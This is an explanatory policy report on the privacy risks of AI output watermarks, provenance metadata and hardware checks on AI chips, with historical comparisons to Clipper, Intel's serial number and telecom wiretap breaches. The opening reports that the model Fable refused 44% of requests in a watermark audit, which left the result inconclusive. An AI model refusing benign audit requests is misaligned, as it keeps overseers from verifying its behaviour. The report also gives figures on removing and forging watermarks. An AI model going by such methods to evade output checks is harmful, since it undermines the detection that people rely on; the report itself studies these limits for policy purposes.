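A redesigned test made the model assemble a forty-digit number itself. Fable's preference among the fruits then varied by 0.57 with the last digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered on particular digits, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a variation as large as Fable's. Anthropic later marked the other two Claude models, and one of them developed a variation of the same size without any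 refusals, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation.

The audit tested only whether a mark exists. Outsiders would find it even harder to test whether the mark also contains information about the user, so for now users have to take Anthropic's word that it doesn't.

Evidence is mixed on how easily marks can be removed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that an opponent who knew the lists and altered 200 of 1,000 tokens would still leave a *z* of about 6.3, and that removal generally requires changing about a quarter of the text. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. For images, *Beyond Generation* (2026) contrasts DeepMind's statements that SynthID survives alteration with work by Han and colleagues, who found that even basic changes can weaken the signal. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence about an output's origin, especially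 when somebody had a reason to remove it.

Forgery is a different danger because it can harm someone who never used AI. Jovanović and colleagues reported in 2024 that an outsider could forge or remove green-list marks more than 80% of the time for less than $50. They did not test Claude's version. A forged "made by AI" mark on a genuine witness statement could discredit the witness. If the mark named a user, a forger could frame a particular person, just as someone who knew a printer's serial number could frame its owner by copying its yellow dots.

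### From one bit to thirty

A mark that shows only that an AI system made a text carries one bit of information. Identifying one user among a billion takes about 30 bits. The longer mark has very different implications for privacy because it acts as a serial number for the user's account, which the user spreads with every text they share.

The simplest way to trace a watermarked text to a user is to give each user a separate key. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a detector that tries every key and picks the user whose key fits best. It distinguishes two errors that are equally bad for the person named: a false positive, in which the detector flags a text that has no mark, and a false accusation, in which the text is marked but the detector names the wrong user.

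Testing an output against more keys raises the chance of a false match. *The Stable Signature* (2023), in which each customer's copy of an image model has its own signature, states the formula. If one test wrongly matches with probability *p*, the chance of at least one wrong match among *N* users is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about *Np* when that product is small. The table applies this formula to an unmarked text of 200 tokens, using the direct probabilities for γ = 0.25 and assuming that the keys are independent.

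| Keys tested | Chance of a wrong match at 75 green tokens | Chance of a wrong match at 90 green tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 0.00000007% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.00007% |
| 1 million | Practically 100% | 0.07% |
| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 48% |

With a single key, 90 green tokens make it practically certain that the text is marked, but with a billion keys, a text that no AI wrote has an almost even chance of reaching 90 under some user's key. Requiring 97 green tokens would bring that chance below one in 1,000, but the detector would then miss more marked texts, especially short ones.

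Small-scale experiments have produced few or no false matches. *Three Bricks* simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts and found no false accusations, because the detector already used a high threshold to avoid false positives. *MOLM* (2025) hid a 28-bit key in images for 1,000 registered users and accepted a match only if at most one bit was wrong. It recognised 98.92% of the marked images and always named the right user when it accepted one. It wrongly accepted four of 20,000 unmarked images (0.02%).

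These results don't carry over to a large service. A random string of 28 bits matches a given key, with one error allowed, about once in 9 million tries. That rate is negligible with 1,000 users, but with a million, roughly one unmarked image in ten would match somebody's key. Also, 28 bits allow only 268 million different keys, too few for a billion people.

*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) found the same growth in false detections for text when there are many identities or the text is short. It proposes separating the signal that detects AI text from the one that identifies the user, so that having many users does not make detecting AI text less reliable. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) proves that at some text lengths, a detector can be almost sure a mark is present while any method of identifying the user will almost surely be wrong.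 A company that can reliably tell that its model wrote a paragraph may therefore be guessing when it names the customer.

Separate signals could also divide power between institutions. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a scheme in which one function detects the mark and another traces the user. A school or newspaper could have access only to detection while a court controlled tracing, much as a tracing authority opens group signatures. Both systems would carry the same risk if the tracing key leaked.

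### Who can run the detector

Publishing the watermark key would let anyone check texts for the watermark. With a green-list watermark, it would also let anyone forge the mark, because the key shows which words to favour. A company can instead keep the key secret and let others submit texts to its detector, but it then sees what they submit. A journalist checking a leaked memo, for example, would send it to the AI company, probably from an account in their own name.

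Claude's text detector is in private preview. Anthropic lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups among those who can apply, along with some business customers that need to check their own outputs. This follows the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with EU law. The Code allows companies to restrict text detection to verified experts because detection is less reliable on short texts.

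In principle, companies have to offer detection for free. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the detector must run in the EU or on the checker's own machine, in line with EU data protection law. Running it locally would be better for the journalist but would make the key harder to keep secret.

Companies must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, points out that a fact-checker currently has to upload an image to each company in turn. One permitted solution is a publicly readable "signpost" in the file that shows which detector to use. Fewer companies would then see the image, but anyone who read the signpost would learn which company's system produced it.

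A one-bit mark can still lead to a user if the company stores what its models write. Once a detector shows that a paragraph came from a company's model, the company can search its stored answers for the paragraph and find the account. The Code treats such logging as an optional supplement to marking, and PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that logging suits text better than other media. A user's anonymity therefore depends on the company's rules for keeping conversations, even when the watermark holds no personal data.

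### Signed provenance metadata

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A C2PA record, usually shown to the public as Content Credentials, lists statements about a file, such as which program made it and when, and contains a hash of the content. The program's maker signs the record and attaches a certificate, so a reader can check who signed it and whether the content has changed since.

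Claude attaches such a record to image files, and anyone can read it with a free tool. Anthropic notes that converting, re-saving or taking a screenshot of a file can strip this metadata. A watermark holds less detail but lasts longer. The Code asks for both in images, audio and video. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so the Code asks only for a watermark there, and only in texts of more than 200 tokens.

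Metadata has room for far more than 30 bits, so rules have to limit what it discloses. PLMJ lists the details the Code recommends adding: the names of the AI system and its provider, the time of creation, the model's version and the type of operation, such as removing an object from a photo. None of these names a person, but a precise time could identify one if the provider's log shows which customer requested an image at that moment.

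While experts were drafting the Code, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, pressed for a stronger rule. Its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) proposed that metadata exclude personal information by default, and that the Code clearly separate data about tools, which should be mandatory, from data about people, which companies should protect. The final Code goes part of the way. It encourages companies to add richer metadata without privacy-sensitive information, and to store such information separately where it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. WITNESS argued, with good reason, that the rule should be in the Code itself because other countries may copy the Code without having Europe's data protection law.

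An AI company signs for all its customers, so the certificate on a Claude image doesn't show which customer asked for it. The anonymity set is everyone who uses the service. But a camera or phone usually has one owner, so its signature alone can identify that person.

### Cameras and phones that sign photos

A camera can sign its photos to prove that a particular kind of device captured them, which is roughly the opposite of what an AI mark proves. As with an AI chip, the private key stays in secure hardware, and a certification authority, often run by the manufacturer, certifies the public key. When the user takes a photo, the camera software calculates a hash of the picture and puts it into a record with details such as the time. The security chip signs the record, and the software attaches the signature and certificate to the file.

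If a device signs every photo with the same key, all its photos share a public key. A person who posts holiday pictures under their own name and a photo of police violence anonymously has then signed both with the same identifier. Google (2025) describes this risk and avoids it on the Pixel 10 by using each key and certificate for only one image, so the signatures don't link two photos from the same phone. A reader learns only that a genuine Pixel camera app took the picture, so the anonymity set includes everyone with such a phone.

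Lynch and Hanna (2025), who announced the feature for Google, write that nobody can relate an image to other images or to the person who took it, but this claim covers only the certificates. The photo itself may show a face or a street sign, and forensic examiners can sometimes match pictures to a camera by the faint noise pattern of its sensor. The certification authority is also a privacy risk, since it issues the certificates and checks that the requests come from genuine phones. Like a Privacy CA for computers, it can protect users only if it keeps no record linking certificates to phones.

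A camera can sign an image it did not capture, as happened with Nikon's Z6III the same year. Nikon (2025) launched its Authenticity Service on 27 August with new firmware for the camera. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found that its multiple-exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one, could cause this error. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to its email to users in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

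The false image had a valid signature. Nobody needed to steal a key, because the security chip signed whatever the camera's software gave it. Signed data is only as reliable as the steps that produced it, and this includes an AI chip's signed report on its own work.

Nikon then cancelled every certificate it had issued since the launch. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that even honest photographers could no longer use the credentials on images signed with those certificates as proof of origin. Other checking sites still accepted the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Revocation works only if every checker looks up the list of cancelled certificates, and Nikon couldn't force them to.

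One-time certificates make the choice harder for the same reason anonymous proofs from chips do. To cancel only the certificates of one compromised phone, the authority needs a record of which certificates that phone received, and that record could also identify an anonymous photographer.

### Whether AI chips mark outputs

No AI chip on sale is known to mark outputs by itself. The software that runs the model adds the watermark when it chooses each token, and another program signs the file. The Code allows marking by the provider of an AI system, by the company that supplied the model, or by a specialist third party, and its provisions on marking techniques don't call for a special chip.

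AI chips don't mark outputs themselves, for a technical reason. A chip multiplies large tables of numbers and cannot detect whether the result is a poem, a weather forecast or a step in training. Any mark the hardware added on its own would have to go into every result, including those where altering a number does damage.

Researchers have proposed a less drastic link, in which software inside a trusted execution environment signs each answer together with an attestation of the chip and the model. *Beyond Training* describes such a scheme for proving which model produced an answer. If the signed receipt given to the customer contained the chip's permanent identity, and people passed it on with the text, two documents from the same machine would be as easy to link as two pages from the same colour printer. The link would be weaker in a cloud data centre, where one chip serves thousands of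 customers, than on someone's own computer. Signing with a temporary key, or proving only that the chip belongs to an approved group, would avoid linking documents this way.

The Code accepts that a company may be unable to protect the key it uses to sign metadata when its model runs on a user's own computer. A single key shared by every copy could leak and make forgery easy, while a separate key for each copy would identify the user.

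### What the laws put in the mark

China, California and the EU now require AI companies to mark outputs. None requires the file to contain the user's name, but their rules differ in what else they require and in how easily someone could recover the name.

| | China | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
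| Media | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video |
| Content of the hidden mark | AI origin; provider's name or code; content number | Provider's name; system and version; date and time; unique identifier | AI origin; further details optional |
| Rule on personal data | Provider logs the recipient when it omits the visible label | Public detector may not reveal personal provenance data | General data protection law, with guidance in the Code |

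China's measures on labelling AI-generated content require a visible label on many kinds of output and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Online platforms have to look for it and tell users when they find it. A stranger can't identify a person from the code or the number, but a company that stores the number with the user's account can look up who made the file.

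Under the rule on omitted labels, a user may ask for output without the visible label, and the provider may agree once the user has accepted responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then log who received the content and keep that log for at least six months. The people most likely to ask include forgers, but also artists and advertisers who don't want a caption across their work. Chinese rules from 2023 already require providers to verify users' real identities, so the log can be traced to a real person.

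California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it starts in August 2026, alongside the European rules. Companies must offer a free public detector for images, audio and video made by their systems. The detector must show system provenance data, which describes the tool. It must not show personal provenance data, which includes personal information and any device or service details that someone could reasonably connect to a particular user. Companies may not keep personal provenance data from the files people submit, and they generally may not collect personal information about the people who submit them.

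This protects the journalist with the leaked memo's photographs better than the other two laws do. The weak point is the unique identifier, which the Act requires in the hidden mark where feasible. The public detector can show a string of digits that only the company can interpret, and the company's records may connect that string with an account. The limits apply to the detector and leave those records largely to other laws.

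A one-bit mark would satisfy Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty began on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission, which has accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must prove to national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

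The rules have the least effect on people who download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. WITNESS told the Code's drafters that no one in the chain had a duty to mark outputs from individual and informal use of these models, and that these users include people who deliberately spread disinformation. It wanted developers to build in the mark during training, but Freshfields reports that the final Code softened the requirements on model developers. Someone determined to avoid a mark can therefore choose a model without one, while customers of large services, most of whom have no reason to avoid a mark, still receive marked outputs by default.

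## How states and intruders could misuse the records

People can misuse a record without defeating the mechanism that produced it. A log that helps a regulator find a smuggled chip would also show a foreign intelligence service where the largest AI clusters are. How easily someone could misuse a record depends largely on their access. The government that ordered a mechanism may only have to change a rule, while an outsider has to break into a system or copy a key. The history of comparable systems that governments and companies have built for telephones and personal computers gives some idea of which dangers are realistic.

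### A government extends the purpose of its own mechanism

A government that requires chips to report their location either receives the reports or can demand them. It needs only a new rule, or a broader reading of the old one, to use them for something else, such as monitoring foreign research. It would then have a surveillance tool that legislators might have refused to create for that purpose. Police use of printer tracking dots spread in much the same way, from forged banknotes to forged train tickets. The Clipper chip is a useful test case because documents released later show what one agency wanted while the US government was giving public assurances.

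The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993. The chip would encrypt phone calls but let officials with legal authority for a wiretap decrypt them. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe the design as insiders, since Smid managed the programme and Denning reviewed it for the government. Every chip held an identifier and an 80-bit "unit key" of its own, plus a "family key" that was the same in all chips. For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary session key. Each chip also sent a 128-bit block of data with the call:

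| Part of the block | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 | Lets officials decrypt the call |
| Chip's identifier | 32 | Shows officials which unit key they need |
| Check value | 16 | Guards against tampering |

The chip then encrypted the whole block with the family key. The phone at the other end could not extract the session key from the block, which was there only for officials.

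Two escrow agents, offices that hold a key on behalf of others, each kept one component of every unit key. Each bit of the key was 1 where the two components differed and 0 where they matched. If the components began 0110 and 1101, for example, the key began 1011. One component alone gave no help in guessing the key. A wiretap would have worked like this:

1. Investigators fed the encrypted call into a special device, which used the family key to read the chip's identifier.
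2. They sent the identifier to both escrow agents, with a certificate of their legal authority. A government lawyer confirmed that the wiretap was lawful.
3. Each agent released its component. The device combined them into the unit key, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.
4. When the authorisation ended, investigators erased the unit key and sent both agents confirmation.

The design protected the content of calls better than the identity of callers. Decrypting a call took the cooperation of two agencies, but anyone with a decryption device could read a chip's identifier without asking either one. The chip's unit key could also decrypt every call the chip had encrypted, so the time limit on a wiretap depended on officials erasing the key.

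The White House had promised that two independent entities would hold the keys. In February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and an office of the Treasury, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994). Both answered to the same president, so splitting the keys protected people from a dishonest official or a thief, but much less from an administration that wanted the keys.

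The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called the programme voluntary and stated that it gave the police "no new authorities". When asked whether the government would restrict stronger encryption if this approach failed, the White House called that "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. Documents that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that the FBI already believed encryption of this type must be compulsory, according to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*.

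*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 comments NIST received on the Clipper chip were favourable and that a petition against it gathered more than 50,000 signatures. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans, 80% opposed Clipper once they had heard about it. Critics objected to trusting the government with the keys, to the secret encryption method and to the reliance on a single supplier. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose a code to which the government held the keys. His objection also explains the FBI's position, since a voluntary system would mostly catch people who did not know about it.

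In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's access. By January 1995 an analyst quoted in the Wall Street Journal was calling the chip dead. According to the Crypto Museum, only one product used Clipper, an AT&T telephone encryptor, and the chip was defunct by 1996. In 1995 and 1996 the government proposed that approved private companies hold the keys to encryption software, but those plans also failed.

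Clipper never became compulsory, but the US government described it as voluntary while one of its agencies was planning to make it mandatory. The Chip Security Act raises the same concern, because it lets the Commerce Department tighten the checks later without another vote in Congress.

### A government puts pressure on foreign users

A government with authority over a chip manufacturer could use the manufacturer's keys, updates or certificates against customers abroad without breaking into any systems. During a trade dispute, for example, it could threaten to disable a country's chips or to declare their certificates invalid.

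O'Gara and colleagues suggest deactivating chips that smugglers have moved to forbidden countries, so that manufacturers can keep selling to nearby countries. Lawful buyers there might worry that the same function could disable their own chips. China raised this fear over Nvidia's H20. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, compared the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip and claimed that the act provided for a remote kill switch. That overstated the House bill, which at the time only asked the Commerce Department to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function.

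The closest historical case is US policy on encryption exports. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption products as munitions. It refused most applications to export products with keys longer than 40 bits, so companies such as Microsoft and Lotus often sold foreigners weaker versions or removed the encryption. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and Clipper's 80-bit keys had more than a trillion times as many. EFF complained in 1997 that the government was limiting exports to what the National Security Agency could crack.

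According to Kehl and colleagues, the government then let companies export stronger encryption if they agreed to an arrangement that kept the keys available to US investigators. In 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse the American approach, and the European Commission rejected it as ineffective and harmful to privacy and growth. A 1998 study forecast that the export limits would cost the US economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. In September 1999 the White House lifted nearly all the restrictions on retail products.

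This is strong evidence that a government may weaken foreign users' security for its own benefit. The policy failed partly because foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. A Time article quoted in *Quote of the day* (Huffman, 2008) had reported the same objection to Clipper, that foreign customers would not buy equipment whose keys the United States held. Buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives because most leading suppliers are in the United States or allied countries. American pressure would therefore probably work better now, at least until other countries developed competitive chips.

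The export limits weakened a product before its sale, and the buyer knew what they were getting. By contrast, a government that could disable chips remotely could change the terms years after the buyer had paid.

### A host state demands a company's records

A state could order a company with staff or servers on its territory to reveal who rented a chip or generated a text. This takes legal power or a threat against local employees, but no technical skill. The state might be looking for a dissident, a journalist's source or a researcher working on something it has banned. A cloud company's account log would be more useful than the chipmaker's records, because it records who was using the machine. In the Reality Winner case, investigators already had the print logs because the agency whose document was leaked kept them. A state searching for a source outside its own offices has to get such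 logs from someone else.

The serial number in Intel's Pentium III processor is a partial test of this threat. In January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III would carry a unique, permanent number, which websites could use to confirm a shopper's identity and companies could use to track their PCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*, the chip would supply the number by default to any website that requested it. Users could turn the feature off, but it would come back on at every restart.

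Every website would have received the same processor serial number from a given PC. *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (Gladman, 1999) warned that this could link pseudonyms used on the same PC, and that in some countries pseudonyms protect people who express political views. A government that obtained the records of a shop and a discussion forum could have identified an anonymous writer by finding the same serial number in both.

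EPIC, Privacy International and Junkbusters, a company that campaigned on privacy, organised a boycott with the slogan "Big Brother Inside", a parody of Intel's advertising. Within hours of the boycott's launch, Intel promised software that would keep the number switched off by default. The organisers met Intel executives on 28 January and decided that the software did not resolve their concerns, Tech Monitor reported. One of EPIC's lawyers pointed out that websites could refuse to serve people who withheld the number.

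Gladman found a technical weakness as well. Under Intel's recommended settings, the number was available from when the PC started until Intel's software switched it off as Windows loaded. Any installed program could arrange to run during that interval and read it. Gladman thought doing so against the owner's wishes would be illegal in Britain. However, the organisations most likely to try included police and intelligence agencies, which are often exempt from such laws.

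Intel confirmed in May 2000 that its next processor would not have a serial number. A spokesman denied that privacy groups had caused the decision but admitted to "an element of negativity" about serial numbers, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). Microsoft told The Register that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. The lack of commercial interest may have mattered as much as the boycott. Intel pointed instead to the work of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, whose successor, the Trusted Computing Group, later adopted Direct Anonymous Attestation.

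The number disappeared before anyone could learn whether states would demand records containing it, so the case shows only that a permanent chip identifier would have made such demands more useful. Nvidia's attestation results also contain a unique chip ID, but websites do not receive them automatically. A state would have to combine an attestation record with a cloud company's log to identify the customer.

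### An intruder takes over a system built for officials

Governments often require companies to build systems that let officials obtain information. An intruder who takes over such a system, such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, gets the same information without a warrant. To get in, the intruder needs a weakness in the network or an accomplice inside it.

In 2004 and 2005 somebody used the wiretapping functions of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, to spy on about 100 people. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. Vodafone used telephone switches, the computers that connect calls, made by the Swedish company Ericsson. The switches' wiretapping system had two parts. One copied calls and sent the copies to the police. The other, which Ericsson sold as an option,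 was the program in which staff entered each authorised wiretap. An auditor could compare the two to find any unauthorised taps.

Vodafone had not bought the optional program, but a software upgrade in early 2003 installed the part that copied calls, so the network could carry out wiretaps without keeping the records that would have revealed misuse. In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders added hidden software that started taps directly and concealed them from Vodafone's staff. The software sent copies of the calls, along with location information, to other mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister, several other ministers, the mayor of Athens, activists, journalists and an employee of the US embassy.

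Vodafone discovered the intrusion by accident in January 2005, when the intruders updated their software and the update stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated and found the hidden program, and Vodafone's chief executive had it removed. The removal probably warned the intruders before the police could locate the phones receiving the calls. A later upgrade wiped some access logs, and Vodafone destroyed visitor records when their retention period ended. It kept another set of logs for only five days to leave room for billing data. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote about the case in 2007, nobody had identified the intruders.

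The American case involved a much larger network. In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act to keep lawful wiretaps possible on digital phone networks. Thirty years later, the FBI and CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mainly in government and politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the group, known as Salt Typhoon, also obtained systems that let agencies with court orders track people's communications.

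An FBI official said wiretap systems were only one of several targets, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The public evidence does not show that the hackers got in through these systems. But a foreign intelligence service could use information about wiretaps to learn which of its agents American investigators were watching. Officials said in December 2024 that the hackers probably still had access to the networks, The Record reported.

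CISA commissioned a report in 2022 that warned the government about weak telecom networks, then withheld it from the public for four years, according to Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. Intruders breached at least nine large US providers. The Federal Communications Commission introduced safeguards in response but later withdrew them. In September 2026, senators from both parties proposed voluntary standards and independent certification instead, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*. The law has required American phone companies to support wiretaps since 1994, but legislators are still debating how to secure the networks.

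For AI chips, the comparable target would be a database of location replies or attestation results. Intruders could use it to learn where chips were, but not to copy models or customers' data. A list of chips under investigation would also be valuable, because smugglers could use it to see which shipments had attracted attention. An intruder who took over a remote shutdown function could do far more damage.

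### Someone forges a record to blame another

A competitor could try to get a company's export licence revoked by making one of that company's chips appear to be in a forbidden country. A smuggler might do the same to divert an investigation. Copying printer dots or some text watermarks is easy, but faking a signed location reply requires a stolen device key and a machine in the right place. The forger gains most when officials treat the record as proof rather than as a reason to investigate.

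Intel's processor serial number was easy to fake. A website could not tell whether a program on the PC had returned the real one. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared it to a national identity card that shopkeepers may not examine, so they must accept whatever number a customer recites. He expected hackers to release software that randomised the number within days. Software that can return a random number can also return somebody else's, so the number would have been poor evidence against anyone. A signature from an AI chip solves this problem as long as the key stays secret.

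The Athens case shows how someone could plant evidence to cast suspicion on others. Some of the tapped phones belonged to Arabs and members of anti-authoritarian groups. One theory was that American intelligence agencies had chosen these people because they feared a terrorist attack on the Olympics. Another was that a Greek insider with a commercial motive had included them to make investigators blame the United States.

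People also suspected a Vodafone engineer who died shortly before the case became public, although nobody had found evidence connecting him to the software. The missing logs could have helped clear innocent people, even though deleting logs usually protects privacy.

Nobody has proved that the taps were meant to frame anyone, so framing has weaker historical support than the other threats. The best-known alleged forgeries in the chip trade, such as the replica servers in the Super Micro case, served to hide the forgers' own conduct. However, anyone who can copy an identity to hide their own actions could also use it to blame somebody else.

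### Where the comparisons fail

Individuals use phones, printers and home computers, and carry their phones with them, while most AI chips sit in a few large data centres owned by companies. O'Gara and colleagues count only a handful of developers of leading models, which typically use more than 100,000 advanced chips. A record that one of these chips is in Oregon reveals something about a company but almost nothing about a person. Comparisons with Clipper and the Athens wiretaps therefore overstate the danger that location checks pose to individuals.

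In other ways the comparisons with Clipper and the Pentium III serial number are too reassuring. Opponents could stop both partly because ordinary customers had other products to buy. Most people never buy data-centre chips and so cannot boycott them, and the companies that do buy them have few suppliers. The chips also have few owners, which makes each owner easier to identify. If only three companies in a country have such chips, knowing the country narrows the owner to three candidates, or about 1.6 bits of uncertainty.

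When people rent computing, records about a company's chips can become records about individuals. A chip that answers chatbot questions may serve thousands of people in an hour, so a record of its activity is hard to link to any of them. But if a researcher rents a whole machine for a week, every attestation it produces that week concerns the researcher's work, and anyone with the cloud company's log can identify the researcher. A location check reveals much less about the researcher, who may be in a different country from the machine.

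Records from a small cluster can come close to identifying individual users. If five people use a university laboratory's eight chips, a record that names the laboratory leaves only five candidates, or 2.3 bits of uncertainty about who used them. Location checks can also expose organizations that run their own hardware for privacy. A newsroom might keep its own server so that no cloud company holds its logs, but a location check would still record roughly where the newsroom is and, if the server moves far enough, where the server has gone.

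Extending the checks to consumer devices would remove most of the distinction. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act leaves out gaming processors, which are in millions of homes. But O'Gara and colleagues note that customers have bought them in bulk and linked them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms. This can be cheaper than buying data-centre chips and may avoid export controls. If the practice became common, regulators would have a reason to extend the checks to gaming processors, and chipmakers would have a commercial reason to monitor how customers use their products.

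CNN Money's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported that many manufacturers were shipping home PCs with the Pentium III's serial number off by default, but that Intel did not consider this an issue for corporate users. An employer's inventory of office computers and a website's record of a home computer can both contain serial numbers, but the website's record is much more likely to reveal what one person does in private.

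Data centres don't protect output marks, because people take the marked files away and share them. The ratings below are judgements based on the technology and proposed rules of December 2026. They assume a large data centre for location checks and attestation, and a large commercial AI service for output marks. A small cluster or a home computer would be more exposed to a host state's demands.

| Threat | Location checks | Attestation | Output marks |
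|---|---|---|---|
| A government extends the purpose | High: Commerce could record every exported chip's location and user, with no limit to export enforcement | Medium: signed reports could come to cover workloads, but this would need new measurements | Medium: a mark that shows only AI origin discloses little, but a government could demand the logs behind it |
| A government pressures foreign users | Medium: a failed check could cost a buyer future supplies but cannot stop a chip | High: the manufacturer can revoke certificates, which would matter greatly if a law required valid ones | Low: a mark cannot disable anything, and users can choose another model |
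| A host state demands records | Low: the records point to a company's building | Medium: a cloud log can link a protected session to a customer | High: an identifier or a stored answer can lead to the account of one writer |
| An intruder takes over the system | High: one database could show where the largest clusters are | Medium: the records identify chips and outdated firmware but not customers' data | High: stored answers can reveal what users wrote, and a stolen key may allow forgery |
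| Someone forges a record | Low: the forger needs the chip's key and a machine in a suitable place | Medium: copying a key is difficult, but the victim cannot disprove the signature | High: researchers have already forged some text watermarks for less than $50 |

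## Limits on who can collect, link and use the records

Most of these threats depend on a record that somebody has kept. A government can't demand a location history that no server stored, and an intruder can't steal it. Once a record exists, its safety depends on keys, laws and officials. But investigators need records to catch smugglers, so every limit on the records makes some kind of cheating easier.

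### Collecting less

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that governments exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from their controls. They also recommend that governments periodically review which chips the controls cover, since today's exceptional chips may be ordinary in a few years.

Even a rule limited to data-centre AI chips covers small university laboratories and newsrooms with their own servers, whose records can nearly identify individuals. A threshold based on cluster size would exempt them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that owners could prove that their chips form only small clusters, with limited bandwidth to the outside. In return, they might not have to give details of their work.

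Exempting small owners from chip tracking gives people a reason to stay just below the limit. If the limit were 100 chips per owner, a smuggler could set up 50 companies that buy 90 chips each and collect 4,500 chips without crossing it. To prevent this, the regulator would have to find out which companies have the same owner. The exemption may therefore mean collecting more information about who controls small owners.

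Location checks can also collect less precise data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a chip can reveal less about its location by waiting before it replies. A chip 100 km from a landmark server in Singapore could answer in about 1 ms. If it waits until 12 ms have passed, the response shows only that the chip is within 1,800 km, assuming signals travel at the vacuum speed of light. That still rules out China, but the chip could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta.

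This is enough to enforce a ban on moving chips to China, but it would miss a transfer to an unapproved customer in a neighbouring country. The delay also would not hide the chip's internet address, and it would not hide the chip's identity unless the chip used an anonymous signature.

A state that controls the maker could remove the waiting time through a firmware update, and a legislature could lower the size threshold, but neither could recover records that nobody had collected before the change.

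### Checking rules on the chip

A chip could also apply a rule itself and report only the result. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. They need to measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a real warhead, but the measurements could reveal secrets about the design. A device called an information barrier takes the measurements inside a closed housing, compares them with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

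The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built prototypes. No arms-control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm warheads.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would build something similar into AI chips. The researcher David Dalrymple came up with the idea, and ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work on it. Each chip would have a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor, like those already suggested for metering computation. The design of this processor, called a guarantee processor, would be public.

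Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to training one model. The guarantee processors attach signed receipts to their results, and later processors add the receipts together. The owner can then give the regulator one signed statement that the training took less than 10²⁵ operations. The regulator doesn't learn the exact total, 9 × 10²⁴, or which chips did the work.

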